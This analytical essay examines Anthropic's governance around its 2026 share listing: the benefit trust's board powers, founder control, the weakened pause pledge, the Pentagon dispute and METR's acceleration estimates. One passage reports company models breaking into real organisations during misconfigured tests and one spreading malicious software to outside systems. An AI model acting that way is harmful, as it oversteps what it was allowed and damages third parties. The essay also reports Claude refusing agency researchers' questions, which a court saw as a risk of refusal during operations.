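Reports have differed on whether the trust fills all four of its seats itself or needs a committee's consent for the fourth. NPR reported after the listing that the trust fills all four. The filing's cover doesn't mention a committee either, and says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect "a majority" of directors. A majority of seven is at least four, but "generally" leaves room for exceptions. If the trust could be sure of only three seats, its directors could not outvote the founders' three without the seventh director's vote.

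An empty seat has the same effect. Jay Kreps resigned from the seventh seat in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him five months later, so it lacked the majority it was entitled to even though nobody had taken it away. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie on the board if he had no conflict of interest. If the three directors chosen by the trust had wanted to stop a release and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. Anthropic changed its charter again for the listing, and the tie-break rule may have changed too.

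The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed in October. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations but exempt companies controlled by another party. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, KSL reports.

### Who the trustees are

The trust is supposed to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. According to CiOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, they serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic. Consulting the company is sensible if it only helps the trustees find good people, but it would be a serious weakness if they never appointed anyone the founders disliked. Outsiders can't see which of these happens in practice.

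In October 2026 the trust had four members. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist and former dean of science at Harvard. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies. Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, had joined only in January and had apparently left by October.

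Anthropic says the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety. None of these four made a career in it, though Stubbs has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, did make his career in AI safety, but he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a widely read writer on AI, describes the trust as a good-governance body and not an AI safety body. The description seems fair, although I think it is less damning than it sounds. The trustees mostly choose directors, and OpenAI's old board suffered more from haste and poor information than from ignorance of AI. A former central banker knows how to make an unpopular decision on incomplete evidence. But the directors the trustees have chosen aren't AI specialists either. Narasimhan has experience of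 testing dangerous products before selling them, but he would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell him what a model can do.

The trustees do have some sources of information of their own. They advise the company's leaders on major decisions involving AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The charter also entitles them to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a change in majority ownership. Neither example would cover an ordinary model release.

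### A dispute over a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, its four trust-appointed directors want two more months of testing, and all seven founders want to release it now.

Because the founders run the company, the release goes ahead unless the board intervenes. The trustees can't order a delay themselves, so their directors must raise the matter in time. If they do, and the trust has filled all four of its seats, the board votes four to three for the delay.

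The founders' 50.1% is of little use against that vote. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to the charter, but not normally on when to release a product. The founders can replace the three directors they already control, but normally only the trust can remove the other four. If Amodei ignored the decision, those four could dismiss him.

The founders could then try to persuade the trustees to replace one of the four. loops noticed that the trust is also party to a "voting agreement", which might restrict whom it can appoint. Neither the voting agreement nor the trust agreement was public in early October. If either gave the founders influence over appointments, the four-to-three majority would be less secure than it looks.

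Founders and staff could also threaten to leave. In 2023 this worked at OpenAI within five days, even though the directors had full legal authority. Anthropic's directors would be at least as vulnerable, and probably more so, because the people threatening to leave would include all the founders. I expect four directors without a successor in mind would give in or settle for a shorter delay.

If the founders wanted to hold a model back and the trust's directors wanted to sell it, the founders would again have the practical advantage, because as managers they could take longer over testing. So the structure works best when the founders are at least as cautious as the directors.

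### How the founders could end the trust

The founders' last resort is to dissolve the trust, which requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a model for extra tests, founders and employees could ally against the trust and "neutralize" its control rights. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

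An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently override the trust and that Anthropic had not published how. The rule that emerged with the listing partly answers this. Outside investors can't end the trust by themselves, even if they are angry about a delay, because a single founder can refuse.

A founder's refusal to dissolve the trust is its best protection. If each founder had an 80% chance of agreeing to dissolve it and they decided independently, all seven would agree only about 21% of the time. But their decisions would not be independent, because they would discuss it for weeks with the same information and the same money at stake, and the last holdout would be under heavy pressure from six old friends.

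How hard the second condition is to meet depends on which votes count. If Class F votes count, the condition is meaningless, because the seven founders already have a majority when they agree. Tallarita and Mowshowitz both describe the founders as needing employees' support, which suggests that Class F votes don't count.

In that case the founders need most of the Class A votes and have about 22%. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* gives the listing price as $83 a share. At that price the founders' shares are worth about $140 billion and the whole class about $630 billion. NPR reports an estimate that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of equity, but doesn't make clear whether this includes the founders. If it doesn't, founders and staff together could have almost 60% of Class A and would need no outside investor. If it does, they have about 37% and would need outside investors' votes.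 Both figures are probably too high, because staff equity usually includes options that carry no votes yet. Employees' Class E shares could also affect the result if ending the trust is one of the limited issues on which those shares can vote.

A shareholder vote at a listed company takes weeks to organise, so the founders could hardly use one to reverse the board's two-month delay of a release. The threat of a vote would matter more, because trustees who know that the founders can abolish them have a reason to save their opposition for the most serious cases, and perhaps to act too late.

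Enforcement is another weak point. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites a legal account that says the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These are largely the people the trust is supposed to restrain. At OpenAI, two attorneys general can go to court over the non-profit's purpose, and its directors can't vote to remove that power.

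Still, Anthropic would find it much harder to drop its public purpose quietly than xAI did. Under Delaware law, a company's board has to approve a charter amendment before the shareholders vote on it. So while the trust exists, giving up PBC status would require both the approval of directors the trust elects and the founders' votes. If the founders dissolved the trust first, they would presumably fill all seven board seats and so control the board's approval as well as their own votes.

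### The founders' money and the staff's

Each founder owns about 243 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and NPR values each stake at more than $20 billion. Each founder planned to sell a little over 3.3 million shares in the listing, which would bring in about $275 million at the final price. The sale would cover only about 1.4% of each holding, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on the share price.

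The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Suppose a safety delay cuts the share price by 10%. A founder with $20 billion loses $2 billion on paper. If she keeps her pledge, the causes she supports will receive $1.6 billion less, and she will have $400 million less for herself.

The pledge therefore weakens the profit motive without removing it. In the nursing home model, a dollar saved was worth 50 cents to the non-profit manager. If a founder values a dollar given to charity half as much as one she keeps, each extra dollar is worth 60 cents to her, because she keeps 20 cents and values the 80 cents she gives away at 40. Her incentives would then be closer to the non-profit manager's than to an ordinary owner's. But, like an OpenAI Foundation director, she could decide that the money for charity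 justifies a small risk. She may also later give less than she promised, whereas the non-distribution constraint binds a non-profit manager even if she no longer likes it.

The founders' pledge doesn't cover their staff. If the $232 billion excludes the founders, employees hold about $44 million each on average, and a 10% fall in the share price costs the average employee $4.4 million. If it includes them, the average is about $17 million and the loss is $1.7 million. Early employees will have far more than recent ones. Many employees joined because they care about safety and might vote to keep the trust. But their shares give them a financial reason to side with the founders in a dispute over a profitable model, and OpenAI's staff sided with Altman when they had much less to lose.

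### When the founders leave

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founder share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. Dissolving the founders' company can also end the arrangement.

As founders leave, founder control could become more concentrated before it ends. For decisions that need a simple majority, it takes four of the seven founders to direct the share, but if only three remained, it would take two. If the rule on dissolving the trust requires only the remaining founders to agree, three people could eventually give the consent that now takes seven.

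Once the founder share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three directors outside the trust's control and decide other general questions. As KSL describes, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a device companies once commonly used against hostile takeovers. A bidder who bought every Class A share might have to wait up to three years to fill those three seats, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

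Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, though it would only choose most of the directors. The seven founders acting together would no longer be a threat to it, but it would have lost the only shareholders with both a majority of votes and a stated commitment to its purpose. Anthropic's filing also allows the Class T share to end or pass to somebody who doesn't share the mission, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility". The directors would then still have to follow the public benefit purpose in the charter, but only shareholders could hold them to it.

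## Anthropic's commitments when keeping them was costly

Anthropic has promised to stop development if its safeguards fall behind, to keep its models out of mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and, more recently, to slow down as AI speeds up AI research. All three promises became costly to keep in 2026. As far as the public record shows, the founders dealt with each as managers, without using their special share, and the trust that elects most of the board had no prominent role.

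### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each level required safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model. If its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, Anthropic would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. The policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close.

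If Anthropic tested its models honestly, an outsider could in principle have recognised a breach of this promise, but could not have enforced the promise. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and the trustees had no veto.

Anthropic loosened the pledge in two stages. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same danger threshold without similar safeguards. In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety work.

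Suppose a new model needs safeguards that take three months to build. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have paused for those three months even if a rival overtook it. Under version 3.0, it might pause if it were six months ahead but could continue if it were only one month ahead. The commitment to pause therefore lapses when the race is closest. Each pause also shortens the lead that the commitment depends on, so two three-month pauses would use up a six-month lead.

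Anthropic's main reason was a version of the argument for staying in the race. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards on its own, such as security against the best state hackers.

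The founders already knew the argument about careless rivals when they made the promise in 2023. By 2026 they were much closer to having to keep it. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, warned in TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

The argument about unclear tests is stronger. A company that must stop when a test comes out badly has a reason to interpret the test generously, so a strict pledge can make the company less honest in its safety reports. But the reports published under the looser policy have had a similar problem.

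Version 3.0 still contains thresholds, including one for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less sure, putting its central estimate just below two and calling a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

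METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's (2026) review of the previous risk report, from February, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Anthropic's judgement about the threshold and its survey count could each be honest judgements or mistakes, but both favour the answer that lets development continue, as one would expect when a company decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold.

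Anthropic moved quickly after METR published its review on 5 November. It had already warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a safety document for Anthropic's newest model, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since the announcement also took future models into account. Anthropic deserves credit for making an unwelcome announcement nine days before its shares began trading, although securities law gave it a strong reason to do so, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

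The pause pledge is the clearest case of Anthropic weakening a promise. The company never announced a pause under the old wording, and it changed the wording before any situation clearly tested the pledge. The founders' view of the competition explains the change better than pressure from investors does, because there is no public sign that investors asked for it. There is also no public account of what the trustees advised, but any objection they made did not stop the change.

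### Two limits on military use

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded access to the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

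Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thought "lawful" was too weak a standard because US law permits some of what he wanted to rule out. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than Google's old pledge. He accepted that the country might need such weapons one day, but thought current models were too unreliable to choose targets without a human.

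Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026, two days after version 3.0 of the scaling policy took effect. On 3 March, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. The government has traditionally used such powers against hostile or compromised suppliers, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out.

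The contract itself was a small loss. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, so $200 million was about eight days' sales. The designation threatened much more revenue, because it also affected companies that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. In a court filing that March, Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions. Anthropic was suing over these losses and so had a reason to estimate them high, but even $1 billion would have been a ninth of that annualised revenue.

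Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results:

| | California district court, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Need for bad intent | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court permanently blocked the designation | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one |

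The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic meant no harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed them that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse during a military operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malice.

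Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported on 13 November that Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling. That ruling upheld the designation, which remains in force unless the challenge succeeds, so the win in California hasn't freed defence contractors to use Claude.

The court's reasoning makes such promises harder for any AI developer to keep. A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks can now look like a danger to its military customers for doing so.

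Refusing may also have brought Anthropic business. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days, and Futurum Group puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion by April and $47 billion around the time of its next funding round. But much of that revenue comes from companies buying coding tools and other business services, and they had many other reasons to buy. Nobody has shown how much of the growth came from the dispute.

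Some of the benefit was predictable. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He could therefore expect a public refusal to help with hiring. But he could hardly have counted on the hiring benefit to outweigh a government blacklist, so the refusal was costly, judged by what the decision-makers could expect to lose.

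Anthropic kept this promise, and was still keeping it nine months later after losing in court. This is enough to refute the Financial Times article's claim that profit wins "every time". The founders best explain the result, since Amodei personally refused despite outside pressure to give in. Many of the staff would probably have objected if he had given in, which made the decision easier. The trust has no known role in the decision.

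### Mythos, the summer pauses and a resignation

Around the time it weakened its pause pledge, Anthropic was also holding back Mythos, its most capable model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later account that the company kept Mythos from general release from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. Anthropic let selected organisations use a preview in the meantime because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. The delay was a real sacrifice if his estimate is right, and no written promise required it. A shortage of computing power might also have made a wide release difficult.

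In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how AI was speeding up AI research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D* (2026) describes the report as a call for the leading laboratories to slow down or pause, and notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale only days earlier. Alongside the report, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did too. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, dismissed the offer as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep.

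The pauses that summer came after accidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, had also paused the riskier practice tasks in which models learn by trial and error.

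These pauses show that Anthropic could stop part of its work quickly, but they are weak evidence of an ethical commitment. Any company with competent legal advice would stop a test that attacks strangers' computers, and repairing the tests was also in Anthropic's interest.

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty in its title. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down but fear what will happen if it does so alone.

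On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so his protest cost him money. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

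### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek agreement with China. The evaluators were the only one of these measures that Anthropic committed to without waiting for others.

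The timing suggests that pressure from staff brought the essay forward, though Amodei had been writing about these risks for years. Dagens PS also quotes the computer scientist Wendy Hall, a UN adviser on AI, who thought some of the alarm might be marketing as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to list on the stock market. She may be partly right, but AI shares fell sharply after the essay, which is not what a company trying to attract investors would want.

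Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company said its call for a slower pace was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research, for which current safeguards would not be enough. This is consistent with the essay's argument, but it also meant that slowing down did not yet require Anthropic to withhold anything it was ready to sell.

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors why withholding a model would hurt the company. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter. Mowshowitz puts that quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, so those models earned over $13 billion. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that Anthropic also had to pay roughly $500 billion for computing power,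 whether or not it used that power. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be nearly $1 billion a week. The company could use idle training computers to serve customers, but it needs competitive models to attract those customers.

Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let the evaluators in but would not slow frontier development on its own. He adds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. On this reading, Anthropic was asking the world to slow down the work its own business depended on.

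That reading needs some qualification, because Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it had recently decided on its own to delay the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve security against theft.

### Ninety miles an hour

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said at the Nasdaq opening bell that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". His statement sounds stronger than version 3.0 because it doesn't mention rivals. But he named no test or date, and Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company had admitted in its prospectus that new models might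 arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had given outsiders their best view of the company's pace. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. They thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it.

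Benchmarks measure well-specified tasks, where progress may be faster than in research as a whole. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is hard to reconcile with a company moving only twice as fast, unless people overrate their own productivity or much of the work doesn't improve models.

On the day of the listing, Amodei told CNBC that AI's help was like being able to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and that Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90. By his figures, the company was moving 1.5 times as fast as before, which is the bottom of METR's range. METR's central estimate is equivalent to 114 miles an hour. "Pacing" in this sense means accelerating less than one could, though an ordinary listener would probably take it to mean slowing down.

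The comparison is rough, since Amodei was not quoting measurements and METR's data end in October, before most of the delay could have had any effect. Outsiders also can't check whether 200 was possible, so they can't tell a company that is holding back from one that is going as fast as it can.

METR's report is evidence of Anthropic's openness, because the company invited the researchers in and let them publish an unflattering conclusion. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Both reasons are plausible, but the second also gives a company a safety argument for withholding what it would already want to withhold for commercial reasons.

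McCandlish said METR's study was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators, who had started by the end of November. Anthropic has therefore kept its promise to admit them, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It will be harder for the company to let them publish something it would rather redact.

In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei made the slowdown more specific. He again rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed legal limits on the pace of development. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had moved the start of initial training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable, although safety research could start at once. According to the same report, Amodei wanted Congress to require every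 frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

The 14-day rule could matter more than its length suggests. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, Anthropic would keep each new model out of capability research for about a third of the time before the next one finished training. Researchers could still use the previous model, so the rule would slow them by much less than a third.

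Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins, and that the products on sale arrived on time. Its author still believes that the company changed its schedule in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. That seems right. Anthropic also lost little in the short term, since a model takes months to go from initial training to sale. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

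The delay is a unilateral sacrifice, though probably a modest one. The founders and their worried staff are a better explanation for the delay than the trust, which has no recorded role in it. Anthropic has made the larger slowdown conditional on what governments and rivals do. Embedded evaluators could partly answer the objection about secrecy by reporting in January whether training started on the new date and whether the security work was finished first.

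## Comparing the companies: does legal form predict conduct?

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the AI Now Institute published *Public Good or Private Gain?* by Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University. Lévesque examined whether the different structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic affected their conduct. Google is an ordinary corporation, while OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs) overseen by different bodies. All three claim a mission to benefit humanity, so if structure governs conduct, they should behave differently when pursuing that mission costs them money. Lévesque compared each company's structure with its conduct and concluded that they all "ultimately move to the beat of the market".

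She attributes this to the cost of AI, which forces companies to keep raising money. She cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That loss is less than four cents per dollar of revenue, so the pressure on Anthropic probably comes more from the roughly $500 billion it has agreed to pay for computing power.

Lévesque also writes that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of their financial interest. This is too strong, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it could expect to lose a great deal. The weaker claim that all three usually follow market incentives fits most of the record.

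Even the weaker version could hide differences between structures. Suppose three alarm makers each promise ten weeks of testing, but when a rival catches up, the first cuts it to eight weeks, the second to six and the third to two. A study that records only whether each company broke its promise will count three identical failures, although the first company's customers are much safer than the third's.

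In *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque names two ways people can try to enforce a company's mission once it is listed on the stock market. They can buy shares and campaign as shareholders, or they can use securities law, which requires listed companies to tell investors the truth. Shareholder campaigns will be hard to win at Anthropic, because the founders can outvote everyone else on most matters. Securities law looks more useful, but Gadinis (2026) points out that it requires candour "without dictating substance". A company can comply by honestly warning investors that it may release dangerous models, and if it fears lawsuits over broken promises, it can make fewer promises.

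### The safety ratings

The most detailed regular comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, like American university grades. The last column gives the grade from the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in December in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*.

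| Company | Legal form | Overall score | Governance grade | Previous overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 (C+) | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a non-profit | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 2.01 (C) | C− | C |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation | 0.65 (F) | F | D |

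The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, are all ordinary for-profits and scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

The only two companies with anything like an outside guardian scored highest, but this is weak evidence that guardians improve conduct. OpenAI, one of the two, beat the best ordinary for-profit, Google DeepMind, by just 0.27 points, while Google DeepMind beat Mistral, another ordinary for-profit, by 1.68. Meta's grade also rose and xAI's fell between the two editions, though neither company gained or lost a guardian.

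The index gives credit for legal form, since "Company Structure & Mandate" is one of four indicators in its governance area, but this credit does not determine the order of the ranking. Without the governance area, Anthropic scores about 2.6, OpenAI 2.3, Google DeepMind 2.1, Meta 1.3 and xAI 0.8, which is the same order. The ranking could still be biased, because the experts knew which company they were grading, and a good opinion of its structure could have influenced their other grades.

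A bigger limitation is that nearly half of the indicators concern what a company has published, signed or written into its charter. For example, a company gets credit for answering the institute's own survey. The institute also says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

Published information about a company's legal form can be out of date. In its July 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute (2025) listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation and reported that Nevada's attorney general, unlike Delaware's, could sue such a company for straying from its mission. xAI had given up the status fourteen months earlier. The institute corrected the entry in its next edition, after the change became public.

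Whistleblowing allows a more direct check, because the 2026 index grades companies' policies separately from how they have treated staff who spoke up. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records that did not match their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for example, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a critic from disparaging it. OpenAI drew a similar criticism, even though its parent is a non-profit.

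SaferAI, a research non-profit, separately rates companies' published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade these frameworks, but its own reviewers did the scoring. They gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The order matches the overall ranking but does little to confirm it, because the same panel gave both sets of grades and the framework grades assess documents rather than conduct.

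A company can have good governance documents and still act dangerously. Whitehead recalls in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper.

The 2026 index also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, the summer's pauses and Anthropic's listing. It described Anthropic's policy engagement as generally positive, but by December Wiblin was criticising the company in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* for circulating a draft federal bill that he thought would make it extremely hard for the government to halt dangerous training.

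### Too few companies, and founders who choose

The five companies in the table are too few to settle whether legal form matters, even if their conduct were rated perfectly. The strongest possible result in favour of guardians would be for the two companies that have them to take the top two places, and that would happen one time in ten if form had no effect on the scores.

Including all nine companies reduces the odds to 1 in 36, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because three of the additional companies are Chinese and one is French, and they differ from the American ones in size, resources and the laws they face. According to the index, Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government regulates them differently.

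Founders also choose the legal form, and those who accept a guardian may already be unusually careful. Suppose half of all founders are careful and keep 60% of their costly promises, while the rest keep 20%, whatever the legal form. If 80% of careful founders and 20% of careless ones choose a guardian, companies with guardians will keep 52% of their promises and the others 28%. A researcher might credit the guardians with this gap of 24 percentage points, even though it came entirely from which founders chose them.

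To isolate the effect of legal form, researchers usually follow the same organisation through a change of form, as they did with hospitals that became for-profit. OpenAI and xAI have both changed form, but AI companies rarely do so for reasons unrelated to their conduct. The need for money, for example, can change both structure and conduct. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure stopped it from listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

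The companies' legal forms also vary less than they used to, which leaves less to compare. Gadinis describes a "quiet convergence" of the leading laboratories on the public benefit corporation. The convergence is incomplete, since Google never adopted the form and xAI abandoned it, but OpenAI and Anthropic are now more alike than they were in 2023.

Other differences between the companies could matter more than legal form. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* calls OpenAI a "Microsoft satellite" from 2019 on, because investing gave Microsoft a chance to steer OpenAI's work. On that view, dependence on a large partner would predict a company's conduct better than its charter does. Wiblin thinks protests, resignations and investigative journalism have worked remarkably well because AI companies fear losing talent. That pressure could restrain a company of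 any legal form.

### Four companies weaken the same promise

By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some of the new versions allow a company to relax its precautions if its rivals do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

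Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all retreated from their ethical commitments, which seems to show that legal structure doesn't matter. Anthropic has a trust and OpenAI has a non-profit parent, while founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent company. If a trust or a non-profit parent protected such commitments, at least one of Anthropic and OpenAI should have kept theirs. The obvious common cause of the four retreats is competition.

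A defender of guardians can accept all of this and reply that nobody tested a strong structure. Anthropic had to consult its trustees before changing the pledge, but they had no veto. The reviewers noted that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases, and they couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop one without the executives' agreement. ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* makes the related criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on moving formal control to people committed to safety. On this reading, such people should have more power.

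OpenAI is the difficult case for that reply. Its non-profit had legal control of the company and could have insisted on the old wording, but there is no public sign that it tried. Defenders have to add that the directors lacked independence or information. This may well be true, but unless defenders specify in advance how strong a structure has to be, they can explain any failure by saying the structure was never strong enough.

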